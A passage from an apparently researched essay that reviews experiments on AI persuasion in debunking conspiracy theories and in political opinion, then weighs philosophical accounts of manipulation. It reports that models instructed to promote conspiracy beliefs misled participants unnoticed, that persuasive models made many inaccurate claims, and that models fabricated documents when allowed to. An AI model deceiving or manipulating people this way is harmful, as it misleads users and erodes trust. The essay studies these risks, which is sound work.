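In the first two experiments, participants thought that the promoting model had better arguments, gave them more new information and was more collaborative than the debunking model. In the first experiment, they also rated the two as about equally unbiased. These ratings suggest that participants did not sense that the promoting model was misleading them. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of dialogue, but more after promotion.

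This result is less secure than it first seemed. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled all four experiments and kept only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, listeners rated the debunking models 0.23 standard deviations higher overall and 0.09 higher on trust. The advantage did not depend on how many false claims the model had made. So listeners don't consistently prefer a deceptive model, although the researchers' discussion still implies that they do. Their preference for the debunking models also doesn't seem to be a reaction to the falsehoods.

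People may be better at noticing bad reasoning than false facts. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements, then showed them a verdict from GPT-3, a much older model. Explanations for false verdicts changed people's minds more than explanations for correct ones. But people found an explanation less credible if its conclusion didn't follow from its premises.

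That fits the World Trade Center example, where readers could judge the reasoning about steel but not whether the temperatures it relied on were correct. A deceiver who understands this will make up facts and reason well from them.

The same study unintentionally shows how hard facts are to check. Danry and colleagues present "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and classify an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. Each author had checked the explanations, following a professional fact-checker's guidance, and at least in this printed example they reversed the labels. Participants in a debunking dialogue have less time and no such guidance.

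### Whether the speaker's honesty is enough

If a debunking dialogue persuades an undecided person that the moon landings were real, their new belief is true. But if they had been randomly assigned to a dialogue promoting the conspiracy theory, they might well have moved about as far in the opposite direction, after a conversation that seemed just as reasonable. They reached the truth because of the instructions the model received, so in Alexander's terms, the truth won by coincidence.

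Participants may have weighed what they read carefully, but they couldn't check it. If the model had given them false or one-sided material, careful weighing would have led many of them to a false conclusion. This is a problem for anyone who defends the dialogues by saying that participants weighed the evidence and the better case won, because their weighing did not reliably favour the truth.

The natural reply is that listeners can rarely check what they hear, and we don't usually hold this against an honest speaker. A competent doctor who recommends a useful drug hasn't manipulated her patients just because a convincing quack could have persuaded many of them to take a useless one. She chose the drug because of the evidence, so her patients' belief depends on the evidence through her. On this view, we should look for the truth advantage in the speaker and listener together, and the truth-constrained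 dialogues had one. They moved people 11.0 points toward the truth and only 4.6 points away from it, largely because the model sometimes refused to argue for the false side.

This seems broadly right, but it requires much more honesty than just avoiding false statements, since people can mislead by saying only true things. An honest speaker also has to give a fair picture, including facts that count against the conclusion, and be willing to change the conclusion if the evidence supports a different one. A model ordered to debunk fails this last condition even if all its claims are true, because it would have argued just as readily against belief in MKULTRA, a real conspiracy. The version in *Just the Facts* that told the model to describe the state of the evidence comes closer. GPT-5.2 may also come closer, since its conclusions evidently didn't depend only on its instructions. But testing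 whether it was following the evidence or just opposing conspiracy theories would require telling it to argue against a true one.

Honesty can explain why a speaker has done nothing wrong, but listeners usually can't see whether a speaker is honest, and may judge by something else, such as a conversational tone. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested the effect of tone on 477 people who asked a supposed health assistant a question and received false information. People trusted the assistant more when it wrote in a more conversational style, apparently because it seemed less like a machine. One of the false answers was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

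In the debunking experiments, a friendly manner made little difference to how far beliefs moved, but the model also gave detailed arguments. Liao and Sundar measured trust after a single exchange, when people had less information to judge by. They gave everyone false information, so their experiment can't show whether tone helps falsehoods more than truths. There is no obvious reason why it would, so a friendly tone is probably about as useful for spreading false beliefs as for correcting them.

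They also gave some participants a way to check whether evidence supported the answer. A small warning icon didn't reduce trust. Buttons that let people verify the information reduced trust only among those who clicked them, as nearly half of the people with a free choice did. Some of those people were probably more suspicious to begin with. Still, inviting people to check may hurt a liar much more than an honest speaker, so a button like this could restore some of the asymmetry that depends on having a smartphone within reach. It would do less against someone who misleads with true statements, because checking would confirm them, as it would have confirmed Clinton's sentence in January 1998.

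## What do studies of political persuasion show about accuracy and tailoring?

Someone who talks a believer out of thinking that NASA faked the moon landings has given them a truer view, but political persuaders often can't claim to have done the same. Whether the American minimum wage should be $15 an hour depends partly on facts, such as how many jobs the increase would eliminate, and partly on how much those jobs matter compared with better pay for the people who keep theirs. Two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the policy, so a language model that moves one of them ten points towards the other's view hasn't necessarily corrected a mistake.

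A political persuader can't defend slightly one-sided arguments by pointing to the result, as a debunker can, if nobody can say that the result is an improvement. Legitimacy then depends on whether the claims were accurate and gave a fair picture, and on why this listener heard these arguments rather than others. The distinction between political persuasion and debunking isn't sharp, because some political opinions rest on plain errors, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and correcting those is much like debunking.

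### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, explained their view, and talked with one of 19 language models, which was told to argue for a fixed side. Then they rated the position again. The conversations covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

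Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed were the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had refined the later one differently after its initial training.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. The more successful method used a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o.

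Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that psychologists had recommended did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which starts with extended listening. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

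This agrees with Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, in which a model without evidence or reasoning lost about two-thirds of its effect. But telling a model to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same information instructions to four models in a study of 12,988 Americans and found no overall gain. The instructions made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive. Its effect on the share of people who took its side fell from 17 to 13 percentage points. The other three models had small gains, well within the margin of error.

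### Elections in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion about real candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). In late summer 2024, 2,306 Americans rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris and then chatted for about six minutes with a model arguing for one of them. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

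The American effects were small, and published accounts disagree about which side moved further. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a Cornell University article, reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, from Science News, reports that Harris voters moved almost four points and Trump voters about 2.3. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, a model moved people by about 10 points when it argued for the candidate they opposed. The American effects may have been smaller because Trump was running for the third time and voters had already heard most of the arguments about him.

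Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions* that the model's persuasive effect fell by more than half when researchers stopped it from using facts. The model was also more persuasive when it discussed policies than when it discussed the candidate's personality. Both results are mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that voters respond to reasons.

In all three countries, models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for the left-leaning one. An AI fact-checker rated the claims and could have been biased, but Waldron reports that the researchers validated it against professional fact-checkers and that politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern. Gordon Pennycook, one of the senior researchers, compared the pattern to the finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information.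 Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that persuasion exploits imbalances in what the models "know". Each country had only one main candidate per side, so the gap might also have more to do with Trump, Pierre Poilievre and Karol Nawrocki than with the right in general.

Whatever the cause, this makes it hard to say what an even-handed political chatbot would be. A company could have its chatbot argue equally hard for each side, but then people who heard the case for the right would get less accurate information. If the company required strict accuracy for both sides, the chatbot might have fewer arguments for one of them and persuade fewer people. Telling the models to stick to facts isn't enough to solve this, since these models had already been told to.

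The researchers randomised which candidate the model supported so that the experiments would not shift opinion overall. This was a sensible precaution to protect the election, but it did less to protect individual voters, whose views of a candidate moved in a randomly chosen direction. The researchers did explain the study to participants afterwards.

### Why persuasive models were less accurate

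Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI fact-checker with web access assess 466,769 claims from the conversations in their study. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
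|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model chooses the replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training to imitate persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use made-up information (one large open model) | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

Instructing models to use facts also made their claims less accurate. With this instruction, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

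Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at the conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points and contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. The average conversation contained between five and six claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. By a rough calculation, people in the most persuasive conversations heard about three times as many accurate claims as usual and about seven times as many inaccurate ones, and they may have come to believe more of both.

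The false claims may not be what persuaded people. David Rand, a senior researcher on both projects, told Science News that lies aren't more compelling than the truth, but that a model that needs a great many facts will "run out of good ones". The data mostly support this. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, and telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. That last test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. If falsehoods are a by-product of padding, a persuader could avoid many of them by stopping when the good arguments run out. The training that imitated persuasive conversations improved accuracy without detectably reducing persuasiveness, so the trade-off between the two isn't inevitable.

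Listeners do little to enforce accuracy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The models were 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters. When the researchers made a model write messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

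Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in how persuasive they were, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

The experiments can't show why extra claims persuade people, which limits what we can conclude about listeners. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In either case, people would be responding to what the model wrote. But they might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be a mistake because a capable model can produce a long list for almost any position. In the conspiracy experiments,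 though, shorter replies with fewer claims worked at least as well. Perhaps a believer with a specific piece of evidence needs one good answer to it, while a general opinion about taxes doesn't depend on any single point.

### From opinions to actions

Facts also seem to matter less for what people do than for what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked British adults to add their names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Of eight strategies, supplying information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act, or to agree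 to small steps first, drew somewhat more signatures.

This is less sinister than it may sound, because the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and someone who agrees with a petition may need a nudge more than another argument. The result still limits what we can infer from the opinion studies. Models changed opinions under those conditions by giving people facts, but a campaign that wants signatures or votes has reason to use other techniques.

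The opinion changes also fade. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after a month. In the contest with human persuaders, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Belief in conspiracy theories, by contrast, hardly recovered in two months, possibly because people keep hearing arguments for the other side in politics, but few come across new arguments that the moon landing was faked.

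All these figures come from people paid to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For some, the assistant argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

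The main obstacle to persuasion was that basic income seldom came up. Forty percent of the people with the persuasive assistant never had a conversation that mentioned it, even after the researchers added economic news and topic suggestions to the home screen. Many users had also given the assistant a summary of their preferences, written by the AI model they normally used, but this information did not create an opening to change their minds.

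### What personal information adds

Personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive in the *Levers* experiments, though many people worry that AI will persuade by knowing a lot about its targets. Giving models information about the participant added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point.

That figure combines the effects of tailoring to people's reasons and tailoring to their personal characteristics. In the first experiment, the model received the participant's initial rating and written explanation, much as the debunking models did. In the other two, it also received facts such as age, gender, education and party. Models given none of this information could still respond to what participants wrote during the conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of giving the model this information beforehand. They provide little evidence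 about the effect of responding to people during the conversation, and they don't conflict with the finding that a dialogue about Charlie Kirk's killing had a far larger effect than a fixed list of facts.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) more cleanly isolated the effect of tailoring arguments to the person. The researchers had 900 Americans debate issues such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, each against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to choose persuasive arguments.

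When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that people would move towards its side were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent who lacked them (interval 26 to 161 percent). Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22 percent higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. These estimates imply that the facts multiplied GPT-4's odds of success by about one and a half, but the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without them was only just significant (*p* = 0.04). Human debaters did no better with the facts than without them.

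Other studies found less benefit from tailoring. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one study but not the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong type of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so guessing at someone's traits can make an appeal less effective.

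The format may explain why Salvi and colleagues found a larger effect. They limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so its choice of argument mattered a great deal. Choosing the most appealing argument in advance matters less when a model can make 25 claims. Salvi and colleagues found no real difference in GPT-4's writing style with and without the personal facts, and suspect that it used them to decide which issues to raise.

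In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins and colleagues compared two kinds of tailoring among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. One version of the dialogue tailored its information to the participant's claim, and another tailored its arguments to the participant's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim more than an unrelated chat or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly.

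The experiments suggest that appealing to values added little once the model had dealt with the participant's claim, which fits the poor performance of moral reframing in the *Levers* study. They don't quite show that persuaders can ignore people's values and only answer their reasons. Both versions checked the facts of the participant's particular claim, so the appeal to values accompanied an answer to the person's reasons rather than replacing it. The difference between the versions was not significant, but there may still be a modest one.

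### Why the two kinds of tailoring differ

Suppose a woman opposes a $15 minimum wage because she thinks it would close small shops. A model that tailors its reply to her reasons has to address that concern, which limits what counts as a good reply. If the evidence supports her, an honest model has to concede the point, and she can notice if the model changes the subject.

A model that tailors to the person might know instead that she is 62, votes Republican and lives alone. None of this bears on whether the wage should rise, but the model can still use it, perhaps by choosing a story about a lonely pensioner who gets to know the better-paid staff at her local café. The psychologist Jacob Teeny gave Science News a cruder example, in which someone asks a chatbot about dinner and learns that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Liking the same food as a candidate may make a person feel warmer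 towards her without giving them a reason to vote for her.

Facts about a person are sometimes reasons, so the distinction can't simply be that reasons are public and traits are private. If the woman earns $11 an hour, the rise would affect her pay, and it is fair to point this out. The distinction depends on how the model uses the fact. Her wage is a premise in the argument, so she can see it and ask whether it supports the conclusion. Her loneliness only helped the model choose the argument and appears nowhere in it.

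Values are harder to classify, because their relevance can depend on whether an argument is about policy or facts. On the minimum wage, someone's belief that full-time work should pay enough to live on is part of their case, so a model that addresses it is tailoring to reasons. In the study of election fraud, the question was whether particular events had happened. Love of country or fair play can't settle whether officials forged ballots. At most, appealing to such values makes people more willing to listen to the evidence.

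An obvious reply is that good teachers do both. They answer the question a pupil asked, and they also explain fractions with football scores to one child and recipes to another. They notice which pupils are anxious and encourage them first. Few people would call this manipulative, and a teacher who treated every pupil identically would be worse at the job and probably less kind.

Using personal facts isn't wrong in itself, as the reply says. The football scores help the child understand why two quarters make a half, which the child could then check with a cake, and the answer is the same for every pupil. The lonely pensioner's story doesn't help anyone understand what a higher minimum wage would do, and a model with different information about its listener might have told an equally touching story about a bankrupt shopkeeper. Tailoring seems acceptable when it makes a good argument easier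 to follow, but suspect when it makes a conclusion more attractive without giving the listener a better reason to accept it.

Teachers can also cross this line. A teacher who encourages a nervous pupil to attempt fractions is helping her think. If he then uses the trust he has gained to win her over to his views on the minimum wage, he is relying on her nervousness to persuade her when he should be relying on arguments.

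If a persuader only answers the listener's objections, important evidence may never come up, as Dollman's conversation with the debunking website illustrated. A persuader who tailors messages with personal data chooses what to discuss, and the listener can't see how. For example, a campaign could tell young renters that a housing policy will lower rents and tell older owners that it will protect the value of their homes. Each message might be accurate in some respect, and a fact-checker who read only one of them might find nothing wrong. The renters and owners would have to compare messages to discover that the campaign had left out the part each group would have disliked.

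## Is the dialogue manipulation on the main philosophical accounts?

A campaign that tells renters one thing and owners another looks manipulative even if each message is accurate, but it is harder to say why. Plenty of harmless influence is neither force nor rational persuasion, so being neither isn't enough to make influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. A good suit is weak evidence of what someone is usually like, yet nobody calls wearing one manipulation.

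Philosophers have proposed sharper definitions of manipulation, and the flag on the Moon is a simple case for comparing them. A language model instructed to persuade someone who doubts the Moon landing accurately explains that a rod held the flag out, and the doubter becomes less confident that the landing was a hoax. The model has told no lies and the conclusion is true, so if this is manipulation, it must be for some other reason.

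The dialogue could be manipulation without being wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is may well be justified. But many philosophers think there is a presumption against manipulation, so a debunker who manipulates at least owes people a justification.

### Getting past someone's reason

According to the philosopher Moti Gorin, the dominant view is that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes these as the abilities to revise beliefs logically, take in new information, weigh options by one's own values, and act on the result. A dean would bypass a professor's reason by having psychologists brainwash her into working harder. Officials who want more power might subvert the public's reason by spreading fear through friendly media and then presenting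 their bill as a security measure. People still think about the bill, but fear makes them give too much weight to safety.

On this view, the reply about the rod isn't manipulation. The participant receives new information and revises a belief because of it, which is what rational capacities are for. The experiments support this, since belief fell much less when the model avoided evidence and reasoning. It is less clear that this second version avoids manipulation, because it relied on appeals such as sympathy for the victims of September 11. Their suffering is a good reason for tact, but it has no bearing on whether explosives brought down the towers.

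In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) suggests that conversational AI may bypass people's reason even when it is accurate and nobody intends to deceive. People vet what others tell them, but the training that makes these models useful may also give them characteristics that evade this vetting. This is a hypothesis, and the debunking experiments count partly against it, because a pleasant manner was much less persuasive without evidence.

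However, people missed many false claims in the dialogues that promoted conspiracy beliefs. This shows that their vetting is weak, but not that the model bypassed it. Similarly, a bank clerk who carefully examines a forged signature and accepts it has used her judgment, even though the forger deceived her.

Gorin's main objection to the dominant view is that a manipulator can use good reasons. The philosopher Claudia Mills had written that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason may work as well for them as a good one. Gorin adds that a good reason may work better. Suppose a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends the time giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and facts you can check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If you later read about the plan in his journal, you could reasonably conclude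 that he had been manipulating you all along, although he had only given you good reasons.

One could reply that the planned lie is what makes this manipulative, and that debunkers have no such plan. That seems right about the experiments, but the example would apply to a company that used accurate debunking to build trust in its chatbot before using it to sell things. More generally, if Gorin is right that sound arguments can be manipulative, then showing that evidence changed people's minds, as *Just the Facts* largely does, can't by itself show that nobody manipulated them.

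It is also hard to define "bypassing" in the dominant view. If it means that reason plays no part at all, the definition misses guilt trips and nagging, because their targets still think about what to do. If it means any non-rational influence, the definition includes graphic smoking warnings, which most people don't consider manipulative.

### Leading someone into error

Robert Noggle's 1996 account avoids this problem by defining manipulation in terms of the manipulator's aim. Noggle holds that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if the person dwells on something that matters little to the question. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Iago manipulates Othello by giving him a false belief about his wife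 and a jealousy that nothing she has done justifies.

On Noggle's account, the relevant standards are those the influencer accepts. A man who tells his friends that NASA faked the moon landings doesn't manipulate them if he believes it, because he is trying to give them what he regards as a true belief. He does manipulate them if he believes the landings were real.

On Noggle's account, the debunking dialogue clearly isn't manipulation, because the researchers think the moon landings happened and want the participant to think so too. The few participants who named MKULTRA are a harder case. The researchers regarded that theory as true, so a participant who became less confident of it ended up with a worse belief by the researchers' own standards. But Noggle's account covers only attempts, and the researchers didn't try to bring this about, so their failure to adjust the instructions doesn't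 count as manipulation.

The dialogues promoting conspiracy beliefs, by contrast, were manipulation on Noggle's definition, because for a few minutes Costello and colleagues were trying to give people beliefs that mostly fell short of the researchers' own standards. The later correction and the scientific purpose may justify this.

Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks manipulation for someone's own good. Patients are more willing to have an operation if they hear that 90 percent survive than if they hear that 10 percent die. A doctor might use this to steer a severely depressed patient towards the choice she would make if she were well. Gorin thinks this is manipulation, though not wrong. Noggle's account seems unable to count it as manipulation, because the doctor thinks the decision he is trying to bring about is right.

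This is a serious limitation for judging whether debunking is manipulative, because debunkers nearly always believe that they are leading people to the truth. If the only test is whether they are aiming at a false conclusion, almost all of them will pass, including some who use dubious methods.

Some of these methods can count as manipulation on Noggle's account, because a persuader can cause one error while correcting another. A debunker who forges a document gives people a false belief about the document, even if the forgery rids them of a false belief about the Moon. The standard for attention might also cover one-sided replies. The reply about Meta's board, for example, directed attention to something less important than Zuckerberg's majority of the votes. But it would count as manipulation only if someone had tried to mislead the participant in this way, and there is no sign that anyone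 did.

Massimo Renzo's 2025 account of manipulation offers another way to criticise that reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo thinks manipulation can consist in intentionally getting someone to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Renzo is writing about action, but the idea extends naturally to belief. It would explain why it matters that the argument about Meta's board was weak, even though that argument led to a truer belief.

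### Playing on a weakness

Other accounts identify manipulation by what the influence depends on. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that people manipulate others by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative language models, similarly describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgments.

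One of Gorin's examples shows the appeal of this idea. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding what he hopes will happen. In a bad week she relapses, her work suffers, and she loses the promotion. He has manipulated her by exploiting the point where her self-control was weakest, though he hasn't deceived her about anything.

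Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of ideals, in ways that are typically or probably not in her interest. In one of her examples, quoted in Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation*, a father who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip.

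Janice's father thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty. Her guilt is appropriate by his standards, so on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating her, which seems wrong. On Barnhill's definition, he can count as manipulating her if the guilt is excessive by a better standard than his. But then somebody has to say what the better standard is, which is easy enough for a belief about a rod on the Moon but much harder for an emotion.

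Giving up a false theory is usually in a person's interest, especially if the theory is about vaccines. They might lose friends, but the reply about the rod doesn't make their beliefs worse, so it isn't manipulation by Barnhill's definition.

Whether the dialogue exploits a weakness depends on what counts as one. Ignorance alone can't be enough, or teaching would be manipulation too. A better test seems to be whether the persuader fills the gap in someone's knowledge or depends on it. The reply about the rod is just as convincing once you know about the rod, and further reading will only confirm it. The reply about Meta's board would be much less convincing to people who knew how the company's votes are distributed.

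This version of the test can be applied to individual arguments, which is useful when one conversation contains 26 claims of varying quality. However, it doesn't help much in judging a persuader who used only good arguments but would have switched to bad ones if those had worked better.

### Using evidence because it works

Michael Klenk's account, which defines manipulation as careless influence, covers that persuader. You manipulate someone if you aim to make them do, think or feel something by a certain method, and don't care whether the method shows them any reasons they may have for it. Roughly, a manipulator would have used the method even if it hadn't shown the person any such reasons.

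On Klenk's account, influence can be manipulative even when good reasons exist and the influencer knows them. A parent who gets a small child to bed by promising pancakes may know why children need sleep, but this is still manipulation because the parent chose the promise without caring whether it helped the child understand. The same goes for a debunker who is right about the Moon but doesn't care how people come to agree.

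Klenk's example from technology is the meditation app Headspace, which sends users reminders to be mindful. To find out whether the reminders are manipulative, we ask whether the designers would have chosen them even if they hadn't shown users a reason to be mindful. If the designers only wanted people to open the app more often, they would have, and the reminders are manipulative. (Klenk's manuscript has the answer "no" at this point, but the definition requires "yes".)

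In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk calls the lack of concern "indifference" because "careless" misleadingly suggests laziness, and many manipulators plan meticulously. A team that spends months testing which message lowers belief most isn't careless in the everyday sense, but it is indifferent in Klenk's sense if it doesn't care whether the winning message gives anyone a reason.

On Klenk's account, a debunking dialogue can be manipulative even when participants receive good reasons and think about them, so that the model hasn't bypassed their reason. This would be the case if the model used evidence only because evidence worked best, and would have used flattery or forged documents just as readily if they had worked better. The worry is fair because the 2024 instruction to "very effectively persuade" specifies the effect the model should have.

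The experiment on the Trump shooting gives some idea of what models do when evidence is scarce. Costello and colleagues found that the model relied less on rational persuasion than in the older dialogues about classic conspiracy theories (down 9.7 percentage points). It more often argued that caution is wise when little is known (up 7.2 points), recommended credible sources (up 6.2 points) and asked open questions that invited reflection (up 5.2 points).

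On the whole, this is reassuring. When the model had fewer facts, it mostly turned to methods that still give people reasons, and caution is sensible when nobody knows a gunman's motive. But the comparison involves a different model and different instructions, so the lack of evidence may not explain the whole change. Recommending caution also served the researchers' goal, since they had asked the model to produce doubt about a plot. A better test would be whether the model recommended as much caution to people who were certain that there was no plot.

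Results from other experiments are less reassuring. Models used stories and emotional appeals when researchers ruled out evidence, and made up documents when researchers allowed it. This suggests that whether the models offered good reasons depended heavily on their instructions.

The main objection to Klenk's account is that it makes manipulation too common. Most sellers don't much care whether an advertisement reveals a reason to buy, so most advertising would count as manipulation, along with a good deal of ordinary parenting. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation needn't be wrong. The reply is consistent, but it makes the verdict of manipulation less damaging. If a debunker manipulates people only in the sense that many parents do, critics still have to explain what is bad about it.

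### Seeking agreement or seeking an effect

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives one account of manipulation in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), which contrasts two ways of using language. In communicative action, speakers try to reach an understanding. They make claims that others may challenge as untrue, inappropriate or insincere, and they are prepared to defend those claims or give them up. In strategic action, a speaker uses the conversation to get a result. Speakers may do this openly, as when two people haggle over a carpet, or they may conceal it. Habermas calls it manipulation when the concealment is deliberate.

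A car salesman might ask what you need and listen closely, but recommend the most expensive model whatever you say. The conversation looks like a search for the right car, but his questions only help him find the best way to sell you the one he has already chosen.

A debunking dialogue can look uncomfortably similar. The model asks about the participant's reasons and answers them respectfully, but its instructions set in advance the conclusion the participant should reach. *The threat of persuasive AI*, an opinion piece in Gulf Times, describes the imbalance as one of risk and reciprocity, since a company's chatbot risks essentially nothing by trying to persuade someone. By contrast, a friend who argues with you about the moon landings might lose and have to admit it.

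By Habermas's standard, the original dialogue was strategic, and it arguably concealed its strategy, because participants had reason to think the AI was neutral. Announcing the goal would make the strategy open, so the dialogue would no longer be manipulation in Habermas's sense, though it still wouldn't be a shared search for the truth. The version that aimed to inform people rather than persuade them comes closest to communicative action. Costello and colleagues found it about as effective, so a debunker may be able to meet a more demanding standard without losing much effectiveness.

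Asking questions, as the "street epistemologist" of Meyer and colleagues did, is not enough for a chatbot to meet Habermas's standard, because even gentle questions can serve a fixed purpose.

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) contrasts centralised digital rhetoric with decentralised truth-seeking. Koralus worries that people who rely on AI to manage complicated decisions will lose autonomy to whoever frames their choices. A debunking chatbot with a fixed conclusion counts as rhetoric, however good its evidence, because someone other than the user has decided where the inquiry will stop.

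Habermas's account doesn't require speakers to doubt what they say, which would be asking too much. A doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking can be sure of her advice and still be open to reasons, because she would change it if a trial showed that it was wrong for patients like him. In a debunking dialogue, the AI's instructions are supposed to prevent evidence from changing its position.

The truth-constrained model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, which is encouraging from Habermas's point of view.

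The table applies each account to a debunking dialogue that uses accurate, relevant evidence against a false theory.

| Account | Is the dialogue manipulation? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | No | Persuading through fear or pity instead of evidence |
| Noggle | No | Trying to cause what the persuader regards as an error, such as belief in a forged document |
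| Exploiting a weakness, and Barnhill | Usually no | An argument that depends on the listener's ignorance |
| Klenk | Yes, if the persuader uses evidence only because it works | Choosing evidence because it gives people reasons |
| Habermas | Yes, if the persuader conceals that the conclusion is fixed | Announcing the aim, or letting the evidence decide |

These philosophers may disagree because some of them are wrong, or because "manipulation" doesn't refer to a single thing. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that no set of conditions defines manipulation, and that its cases are united by their resemblance, in varying degrees, to operating a person like a machine. Barnhill has suggested that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. In the debunking dialogues, those features are the fixed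 conclusion and the possibility that the persuader would have used anything that worked. Both features concern someone's aims, but it isn't clear whose aims those are.

### Whose aim counts?

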